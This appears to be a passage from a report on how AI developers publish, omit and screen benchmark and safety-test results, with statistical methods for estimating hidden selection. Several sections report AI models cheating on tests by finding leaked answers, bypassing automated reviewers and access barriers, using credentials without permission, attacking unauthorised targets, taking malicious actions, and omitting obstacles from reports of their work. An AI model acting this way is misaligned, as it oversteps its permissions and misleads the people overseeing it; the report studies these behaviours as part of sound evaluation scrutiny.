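Another possible explanation is that the auditor flags hard tasks more readily. An easy bug may need a one-line fix that every programmer would write the same way. The auditor has instructions to ignore that kind of overlap, so it could clear the task even if the model had memorised it. A hard bug needs a longer fix with more room for distinctive choices, so a match is easier to spot. The model must also produce something close to a working fix before the auditor can find much resemblance, and only the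 strongest model does so on the hardest tasks.

Filtering would then narrow the lead even without any memorisation. Suppose a strong model solves 91 of 100 tasks without memorisation and a weaker one solves 76. The auditor wrongly flags ten hard tasks, of which the strong model solved nine and the weaker one five. On the other 90 tasks, the strong model's score barely changes, to 91.1% (82 of 90), while the weaker one's rises to 78.9% (71 of 90), so the lead shrinks from 15 points to 12.2. Anthropic saw the same pattern, which alone can't show how much Mythos Preview had memorised.

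To separate the two explanations, a developer could run the auditor on tasks that no model could have seen, where any flag would be a false alarm, and count the flags at each level of difficulty.

### A hundred rewritten questions

Anthropic tested for memorisation more directly on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered the test's images out of the training data, but a text search found most of the question-and-answer pairs there, so excluding every exposed item would have eliminated most of the test.

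Staff instead took a subset of the questions and changed each question or its image so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed roughly the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had only memorised the old answers would do worse on the new questions. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the 100 rewritten questions than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to Mythos Preview's score.

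Comparing scores on the original and rewritten questions gives stronger evidence than searching for copied text, because it measures how a model performs when a memorised answer no longer works. But when three models from three companies all score higher on the rewritten questions, the most likely reason is that those questions are slightly easier or clearer. This can hide the effect of memorisation. If memorisation adds five points to a model's score on the originals, and the rewritten questions are seven points easier, the model still scores two points higher on the rewritten set. Testing a model known never to have seen the charts could show how much easier the new questions are, but Gemini and GPT may have seen them, since the charts are widely available online.

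The set also has only 100 questions, so the comparison could miss a modest effect. For a model that scores around 86%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The rewrites test only whether a model remembers answers. Where Anthropic changed the question but kept the image, a model that remembered the chart itself, perhaps from the text of the original paper, would still have an advantage.

### Withholding a score or printing it with a warning

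Rewriting was less practical for MMMU-Pro, whose score Anthropic left out of the same card, telling readers that it would normally have reported it. The test's images had reached the training data mostly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents, and few of the questions could easily be rewritten at the same difficulty. Anthropic could have rewritten the questions about charts and figures, but there were not many, and it thought they would give a biased picture of the whole test.

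Even with that notice, readers lose a useful ceiling on what the model would have scored without contamination, since contamination normally raises scores. In February, Anthropic had reported MMMU-Pro results without tools of 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73.9% for Opus 4.6, behind GPT-5.2 at 79.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 81%. If Mythos Preview had scored 78% even with help from its training data, readers would have learned that it probably still trailed on this test. They would have learned much less from a score of 95%. The earlier results don't show why Anthropic omitted the new one, and the images were in the training data regardless of the score. But Anthropic didn't say in its explanation whether anyone had seen the score before making the decision, which would have been useful to include.

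One reason to withhold a contaminated score is that people copy scores into tables without the warnings, and placing it next to a rival's clean score is misleading. In the same card, however, Anthropic reported a score of 86.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It warned that some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data, and it tried to measure the effect. Without web access or time to reason, Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those replies were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic counted only short ones, got 15.1%, and suggested that this was a better upper bound on memorisation.

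If Mythos Preview had memorised 15.1% of the questions and got them all right, removing them would lower its score from 86.9% to 84.6% (71.8 points out of the remaining 84.9). That barely changes the estimate of its own ability, but contamination could easily account for its 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6, which scored 83.7%. The memorised share could also be higher than 15.1%, because a model might recall some answers only after reasoning for longer.

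Anthropic could have printed the MMMU-Pro score in the same way, outside the summary table and with a warning beside it, but it left the test out of the multimodal chapter of its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That chapter covers nine other tests.

### Marking an answer wrong or removing the question

Models with web access can also find leaked answers during a test. If the test measures dangerous abilities, this makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The record of the session usually shows what the model did. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reviewed these records for the 40 Cybench hacking challenges and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the web in three cases and o3 in one. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded an online write-up of the challenge and submitted the secret code it found there.

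When a developer finds that a model looked up a leaked answer, the developer can mark the answer wrong or remove the question. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, ten of them by looking up leaked answers. Marking those ten wrong lowers its score to 60%, while removing the questions lowers it to about 67% (60 of 90).

| Treatment | Score | What it assumes about the ten questions |
|---|---|---|
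| Leave the answers in | 70 of 100, 70% | The model would have solved all ten anyway |
| Remove the questions | 60 of 90, 66.7% | It would have solved them as often as the rest |
| Mark the answers wrong | 60 of 100, 60% | It would have solved none |

Removing items can inflate a model's score, because a model may be more likely to look up an answer when it can't work one out, and those harder questions then drop out of the score. Marking the answers wrong underrates a model that could have solved the questions without the leak, but it keeps all 100 questions in the score, so different models are still compared on the same questions.

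In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Sonnet 4.6 after a better detector found nine more BrowseComp questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic counted the nine answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 74.72% (946 of 1,266) to 74.01% (937 of 1,266). If it had removed the nine questions, the score would have been 74.54% (937 of 1,257).

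The corrections also give some idea of which treatment is more accurate. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran 11 flagged questions on a version of Sonnet 4.6 in which several copies of the model work together, and it still got five right. The published score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, a drop of seven questions, although five correct answers out of 11 would imply a drop of six. Anthropic did the same for Opus 4.6, which got eight of its 11 right. Together, the models answered 13 of the 22 flagged questions without the leak. If Sonnet 4.6 had answered four of the nine questions it lost, its score would have been 74.33%, roughly halfway between the two treatments. Rerunning is the best option when a developer can block the leak, which is possible for a web page but not for something a model learned in training.

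None of these differences exceeds one percentage point, and the correction for Opus 4.6 working alone was even smaller, from 83.97% to 83.73%. They are useful mainly for showing the arithmetic, but they also show that the original detector missed cases in both models. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent cheating and encourages evaluators to describe their review methods when they report results.

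For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic tries to keep models from finding leaked answers by blocking websites known to discuss the test. It publishes the blocklist, so outsiders can use the same one or point out missing sites. For Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model also read every transcript for signs of leaked answers. Staff checked the transcripts it flagged and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. By July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic was also publishing a blocklist for BrowseComp.

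### From screening old tests to using new ones

Anthropic put less effort into screening SWE-bench for later Claude cards. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 had solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% of Pro. It referred readers to the April analysis of Mythos Preview for memorisation, but that analysis covered a different model's answers, so it can't show what Mythos 5 had memorised. In July, Anthropic reported 96.0% on Verified for Opus 5 and did not mention screening alongside the SWE-bench scores. By then, OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores.

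Anthropic has instead added tests that are too new for the model to have seen. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026. Anthropic tested it on the June edition of ArxivMath, a monthly set of problems taken from recent research papers, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad held that July, where it earned full marks. Anthropic also used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that avoids contamination because its creators wrote the tasks from scratch rather than taking them from public projects.

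A developer that uses a new enough test doesn't need a detector or a cutoff, and has no flagged items to remove. But these tests are small. The June edition of ArxivMath has 49 problems, so each is worth about two points, and the Olympiad has six. A test also stops being new once the next model's training data includes it, so developers must keep changing tests, and scores from different editions are hard to compare. Anthropic used the March and April editions, with 71 problems, for Mythos 5, so a reader who wants to know whether Opus 5 is better at mathematics than Mythos 5 needs both models' results on the same edition.

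## Choosing which benchmarks and safety tests to publish

Readers can compare two companies' models on a test only if both companies publish a result. For most of the benchmarks in 2025 model announcements, only one company published a result. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models from 11 developers. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

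### Which benchmarks companies announce

Baack and colleagues chose 11 developers that ranked high in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and that Stanford's AI Index listed as makers of notable models. Seven were American or European (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They read every announcement and recorded each benchmark by hand. They counted variants of a benchmark as one unless the test itself worked differently, so small differences in naming don't explain the low overlap. The announcements of 27 models named no benchmarks.

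The most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME maths competition, appeared in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Companies also disagreed about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the releases that reported it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

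There are legitimate reasons for some of this variety. The dataset includes models that make images, audio or video, and programming tests don't apply to an image generator. Developers also write their own benchmarks, and 36 of the 231 came wholly or partly from a company that used them on its own models. But even if no other company used any of those 36, there would still be 110 benchmarks from elsewhere that were each used by only one developer.

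Developers did not seem to avoid benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in the dataset came after FutureHouse's report.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or social bias. Companies usually put those results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues left out because they were studying what companies tell the general public. The dataset therefore can't show that a company skipped its safety tests. It also can't include tests whose results a company withheld. Baack and colleagues think companies probably run many more tests than they announce, but an announcement doesn't show how many, or whether the unpublished scores were worse.

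The problem continued in 2026. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) describe a week that September when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. They found that the companies often tested different things, and that results on the same benchmark could come from different versions, tools or settings.

### What companies report about social effects

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?*, did include system cards. They examined 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. The table shows the average scores of reports from companies, leaving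 out those from universities, governments and nonprofits.

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.95 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.74 |
| Unequal performance | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 0.57 |
| Financial costs | 0.51 |
| Privacy | 0.29 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 |

The last topic is the people who label training data and screen harmful material. Only about 12% of developers' reports, across all kinds of organisation, mentioned these workers. Outsiders can't supply this information, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

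Developers' own evaluations scored 0.72 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.62. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic. A paper entered the average for bias only if it evaluated bias, but a developer's report that never mentioned bias counted as a zero.

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined, especially on environmental impact and bias. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models released in the same quarter of 2025. The trend for bias was less steady, with the average rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023.

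Different developers release models in different quarters, so it is safer to follow one company at a time. Meta and Google cut back their reporting on different topics. Meta's reports scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and never more than 1 afterwards, but they scored 3 on environmental costs for every model except Llama 3. Google scored 3 on environmental costs for its 2021 model GLaM and 0 for all four versions of Gemini in the study.

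The study also includes testimony about motives, which is rare in this field. An employee of one company told the researchers that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. These remarks make deliberate omission more plausible, but they come from a few anonymous interviews, and neither person identified a result that a company had withheld. The scores can't distinguish tests that nobody ran from tests whose results stayed private. They also don't cover dangerous abilities such as helping to make a pathogen.

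### From one system card to the next

Readers can compare consecutive system cards to find individual tests that have disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on July 9, a month before the August card with the results for gore and extremism. It covers Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI published the card for their successor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

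| Test or figure | July card | September card | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Sol scored 1.000 | Dropped | Saturated |
| Search and Function-Calling | Sol scored 0.910 | Dropped | Saturated |
| Overwriting users' data | Sol scored 0.83 | Not in the model-safety chapter | None in that chapter |
| Forecast of harmful content in ChatGPT | Included | Not in the chapters on model safety or alignment | None in those chapters |
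| HealthBench | Included | Kept, though near its ceiling | Completeness |
| Tests of obeying restrictions | None of these | Three added | To measure rule-breaking better |

The first two tests measure resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or web page. OpenAI dropped both because recent models had saturated them. This is clearly true of Connectors but less clear for Search and Function-Calling, where Sol fell short by nine points and Luna by ten. Astra may well have scored close to 1, but OpenAI didn't print its score beside the explanation. The July table also has a dash for GPT-5.5's score on this test, with no reason next to it.

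The prompt-injection tests that OpenAI kept were even closer to their ceiling. On one, the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and on another Astra scored 99.99%, which OpenAI itself calls saturated. Saturation therefore can't fully explain which tests it dropped. OpenAI also published results from a harder test by Gray Swan, an outside company. Given 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If OpenAI had wanted to hide a weakness to prompt injection, it would have had more reason to leave out that result, so concealment is not a good explanation either.

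The Astra card omits the test of overwriting data, which measures whether a coding model avoids destroying the user's changes. This omission looks more suspicious at first, because Sol scored 0.83, down from GPT-5.5's 0.88, and a developer reporting selectively would drop a test after its score fell. But the card's alignment chapter has a new test, set in simulated workplaces, that counts destructive actions along with other harms. Without instructions on when to ask permission, Sol caused some kind of harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%.

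The new test does not fully replace the old one. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases on the new test, far below the 17% implied by its July score, so the two tests must measure different things. Astra took no destructive actions on the new test, but readers can't tell from this whether Astra reversed the July decline.

The missing forecast matters more for judging ordinary use. In July, OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how Sol would behave, a method it had already tried on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It predicted that violations of its policy on sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The corresponding chapters of the Astra card forecast only coding work by OpenAI's own staff, where flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34 across 54,218 tasks. OpenAI said in July that it was still expanding its use of the method and had applied it only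 to Sol, so lack of time is a plausible reason for the missing forecast.

### When new tests favour the new model

OpenAI added three tests of whether a model respects limits on what it may do. In the first, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an action, and the model fails if it retries something similar or bypasses the reviewer. Sol failed 5% of the time and Astra never did. In the second, the model meets a barrier such as a message denying access. Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. In the third, the model is given extremely hard hacking problems, along with a planted easier target that it has no permission to attack. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

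OpenAI had already warned in the July card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, and described a case in which Sol used credentials without the user's permission. The new tests measure that tendency in specific situations. OpenAI developed the third test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which similar hacking problems played a part.

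New tests can also make a new model look better than it is, since a developer that tries ten can publish only the three on which the model improved most. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it couldn't have trained Astra on them, but it could still have chosen them for their results. OpenAI did publish a new test on which Astra behaved badly. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, which included planting harmful code in other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra still took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs.

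The tests listed in OpenAI's cards changed again in October. The contents list of the October 7 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has no heading for the planted target between the test of barriers and the tests of deception. The heading returns in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on October 26 for GPT-6.1 Terra. Its absence from the earlier update may mean little, because OpenAI had already added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card in September. Both October documents add a test called MentalHealthBench, and the October 7 update also adds one called Blocker Deception.

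OpenAI's next card, in November, reported that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that even the unchanged alignment scores are a bad sign, because models are getting better at recognising tests, so a level score may hide a decline.

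Developers can also revise a card after publishing it. On September 9, OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card, saying it was confusing. The chart compared measures of how often models reason about being graded or monitored. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which had come from a misconfigured test. It listed both changes in a log at the top of the card, but readers who did not save the first version can't judge whether the chart was confusing or OpenAI just disliked what it showed.

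Tests also disappear from Anthropic's cards, as MMMU-Pro did in April, but the company kept Cybench in the same card despite considering it saturated.

### Explanations that compete with concealment

Dropping a test from a report is selective reporting only if the result influenced the decision. The useful evidence therefore shows that the developer would have dropped the test even if the model had scored better.

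Saturation is the easiest explanation to check, because the earlier scores are public. It is convincing when a developer sets a cut-off in advance, applies it to every test and publishes the final score of any test it retires. Keeping a saturated test in the card takes one line. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, is approaching saturation, and recommends a newer version, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI still reported all four versions for Astra, including one on which Astra scored the same as Sol.

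Cost is a problem for many testers. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running benchmarks on leading models grows 3- to 18-fold a year. One academic project spent $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, or about $490 for each pairing of model and benchmark. Testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, cost $26,000.

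Sums like these could stop a university team, but they are small for a company that used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For such a company, staff time is probably scarcer than money. If developers drop tests because of cost, the expensive ones should go first, whatever their results. Cost doesn't explain why a developer would drop a cheap multiple-choice test and keep expensive ones.

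Fast releases can also limit testing. The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards came out eight weeks apart. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the time was so short. A developer that ran out of time can publish the missing results a few weeks later. If they never appear, or if only the good ones do, lack of time becomes a less convincing explanation.

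Sometimes a test no longer fits the product. Baack and colleagues found that as 2025 went on, announcements gave less space to maths, coding and general knowledge, and more to tasks in which a model plans and uses tools. All 12 planning benchmarks they recorded were published that year. This matches a real change in what companies sell. A reader can judge a particular case by checking whether customers still use the model for the work that the old test measured. Astra still works as a coding agent, for example, so a test of overwriting users' files is still relevant.

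Developers have good reason to withhold a dangerous protocol or a working attack, but a score seldom reveals either, though a very high one could help attackers choose which model to use. A developer's claim that it withheld details for safety is more credible if it withholds the same details when the results are good, and if a government tester has seen the full version. The claim is less credible if the developer published the same kind of score for its previous model and can't explain why publishing it has become more dangerous.

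Developers also keep test questions secret so that the answers don't end up in training data. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a complaint that makers of legal benchmarks either publish everything and risk contamination or report selectively and too broadly to be useful. A developer can instead hide the questions but publish the score, the number of items and the rules for leaving items out. Once a developer retires a test for good, this reason for secrecy no longer applies. OpenAI could now release its two old prompt-injection tests and let outsiders run Astra on them, unless the attacks would still work on other models.

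A pattern across many tests would be stronger evidence than any single case. Suppose a card reports 40 tests, and the model did worse than its predecessor on ten of them. The next card drops eight of the 40. If the drops had nothing to do with the results, about two of the eight would be expected to come from the ten declines, and six or more would do so only about once in 800 cases. Even six or more would not prove concealment, because a decline might have led the developer to discover that a test was faulty. But it would be hard to believe a developer who said it dropped the tests because they were saturated, since a model's score on a saturated test has little room to fall.

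### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Critics accused the company of putting speed ahead of openness. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, replied that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.

The card appeared 22 days after the release, on April 16, and outside experts complained that it contained little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a voluntary promise about safety reporting that it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

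If Google had finished its safety tests before the release, as Doshi's reply indicates, then the report was delayed by writing, review or company policy, not by a wait for results. This does not mean the results were bad. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether an "experimental" label should postpone a safety report when the public can already use the model. The label matters less to users than to the company, because it does not change the model's risks.

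Google has continued to publish model cards, including one in 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI has also left a gap in its safety reporting, because its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Readers who wanted safety results for Pro had to rely on those for Thinking.

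## Estimating from outside what was left out

When a developer says how many items it dropped, readers can work out the highest and lowest possible scores on the full test. They can't do this if the developer never mentions a test or a version of its model. They can still calculate how much unreported material it would take to overturn a published result, or predict a missing score from the published ones, but neither method shows what the developer left out.

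### The file-drawer number

Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, started from a worst case in which researchers study many effects that do not exist, journals print the 5% of studies that look significant by chance, and the other 95% stay in file drawers. Nobody can count the unpublished studies, so Rosenthal asked how many there would have to be to overturn the published finding.

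The method uses each study's Z, the number of standard errors between its result and no effect. To combine k studies, a reader adds up their Z values and divides by √k. In a one-sided test, the combined result is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645. Hidden studies that average zero add nothing to the sum but increase the number of studies, so the combined value falls. The file-drawer number, X, is the number of hidden studies that would bring it down to 1.645:

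X = (sum of the Z values)² ÷ 1.645² − k

Suppose ten published studies have an average Z of 1.5. Their Z values sum to 15, which gives an X of 73.1, so it would take 74 hidden studies to make the combined result non-significant. A reader who doubts that so many unpublished studies exist can trust the finding a little more. The manual page for metafor's *fsn*, a program that calculates X, makes clear that X is not an estimate of how many studies are missing.

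The method's best-known weakness is its assumption that the hidden studies average zero. If journals publish the significant results, the hidden studies average below zero, at about −0.11 when there is no real effect and the cut-off is 5%. With that average, 36 hidden studies would overturn the ten published ones, about half as many as the formula suggests.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

An AI developer can leave entire versions of a model out of its reports. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions there at once, saw the scores privately, and published only the score they preferred.

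The researchers collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

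Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they ran an experiment with Cohere's own models. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which means a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly one time in four. Even so, a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so Arena's users probably preferred one version of the larger model to the other.

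The paper's simulation is less convincing. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had drawn the simulated scores from a bell curve whose arbitrary width determined the size of the gain. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes an alternative simulation based on real Arena data. By Arena's figures, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new users vote. Arena also argued that when versions really differ, helping a company find the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose.

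The two sides disagreed about whether the practice was secret, and both had a point. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, had published rules in March 2024 that let a company test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the result privately and withdraw the model. But Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not.

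Private testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues collected far more user prompts with three versions on the site than with one. They also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. On ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, the copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival model, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower than the first on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

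Meta's public entry caused a separate dispute. Arena said in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version of Llama 4 that the public could download.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 30, 2026, Arena marks a score "preliminary" if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a model's score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to ban withdrawals and limit how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three. Arena did neither, and an undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets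 companies withdraw unreleased models and test as many versions as the system can handle.

### How much the best of several versions gains

The size of the advantage depends on how noisy the scores are, how many versions the company tries, and how similar their errors are. Suppose a company tests k equally good versions and publishes the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the versions' true ability by:

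gain = E(k) × σ × √(1 − r)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score, and r is the correlation between the noise in different versions' scores. E(k) is the average value of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.0 for 27 draws.

Correlation reduces the gain because some of the noise is common to all the versions. If a test happens to contain easy questions, every version's score rises, which adds nothing to the gain from choosing the highest. That gain comes only from the noise that differs between versions, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r). The table gives the gain as a multiple of σ.

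| Versions tested | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 |

The first few versions raise the expected best score the most. If the scores are independent, going from one version to ten raises it by more than 1.5 standard deviations, while going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation.

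The formula also explains much of the disagreement about Arena. Different users vote on each version, so the noise in the scores should be largely independent. If the standard error is 11 points, as in the Aya experiment, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points. Arena's figure of an 11-point gain for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for models with 3,000 votes.

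On a fixed benchmark of 500 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. The best of 27 independent versions would gain 3.6 points by chance. But versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, which reduces the gain to 2.5 points if the correlation between their scores is 0.5, and to 1.1 points if it is 0.9.

In practice the versions are rarely equally good. Suppose their true abilities vary as much as the independent noise in their scores. The best of 27 would then score about 2.8 noise standard deviations above the average version, and half of that lead would be real. A test on new questions would remove only the half due to noise. New votes on Arena also remove this inflation, but slowly if the site pools them with the old ones. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, a pooled score would still contain 60% of the original inflation.

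### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tested or how closely the versions' scores were correlated. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore adapt Rosenthal's question and calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that any of its versions was better.

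Their calculation requires the size of the lead, in standard errors, and the correlation between the two published models' scores. An auditor can estimate both from public question-by-question results. The auditor must also assume a minimum correlation between the hidden versions, because that correlation cannot be estimated from public data.

Yang and Chen then suppose that every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival, the case in which luck is most likely to produce a false lead. For each number of versions, they calculate the probability that the best version would lead by at least the published margin. They report the largest number of versions for which this probability is at most 5%. They repeat the calculation for different minimum correlations to produce a sensitivity curve.

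For example, a curve might give 17 hidden versions at a correlation of 0.56. The lead would then still be significant if the company had tested up to 17 versions and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, but not if it had tested 27. The curve doesn't estimate how many versions the company tested.

The next table shows the lead a company would need if it had tested 27 versions and the published models' scores had a correlation of 0.5.

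| Minimum correlation between versions | Lead needed, in standard errors | Number of independent tries with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Without any hidden versions, a lead of 1.645 would be enough.

The correlation between versions is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 maths questions from GSM8K. The versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The second figure was lower because the overall score gave the two tests equal weight, so the much smaller maths test contributed 91% of the score's noise, and the versions agreed less often on maths. An auditor who used 0.90 would greatly overestimate how many hidden versions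 a lead could survive.

The answer also depends on what is treated as the random sample. The correlation is 0.46 when the sample is the individual questions. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen used MMLU's 57 subjects as the sample instead.

The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, had 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. When the method was applied to these cases, the lead was not significant in 391 of them, even assuming that nobody had tested any hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test required. So for nearly all these pairs, the benchmarks were too small to show which model was better, with or without hidden testing. The rankings may still have been right, and the leaderboard may still have been able to separate models that were far apart.

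Two of the other three leads also lost support under the assumption of 27 hidden versions and a minimum correlation of 0.56. The third fell outside the range in which the method works, although a cruder correction still supported it. The leaderboard's top model led by 2.61 standard errors. With 27 hidden versions, that lead would keep its support only if the correlation between them was at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the leaderboard's second version passed every correction in the main audit.

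The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, so it's an illustration and not an estimate for anyone on this leaderboard. Public records show that 68% of the 1,663 organisations that submitted models submitted at least two, and 3.2% submitted at least 27.

The method assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve and that the versions' scores are about equally noisy. The assumed correlation has to hold for every pair of versions, because even one unusual version gives the company an extra chance of a lucky score. The company must also have chosen its set of versions before seeing any results. Developers who use test scores to decide what to train next are unlikely to have done this, and the method's guarantee does not hold when they choose versions that way. Outsiders would need the company's records to check.

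### Predicting a score that nobody published

A missing benchmark score is easier to estimate than the number of hidden versions, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model explained most of the differences between models. One tracks general ability, and the other shows whether a model is stronger in areas such as coding and long documents or in web search and competition maths.

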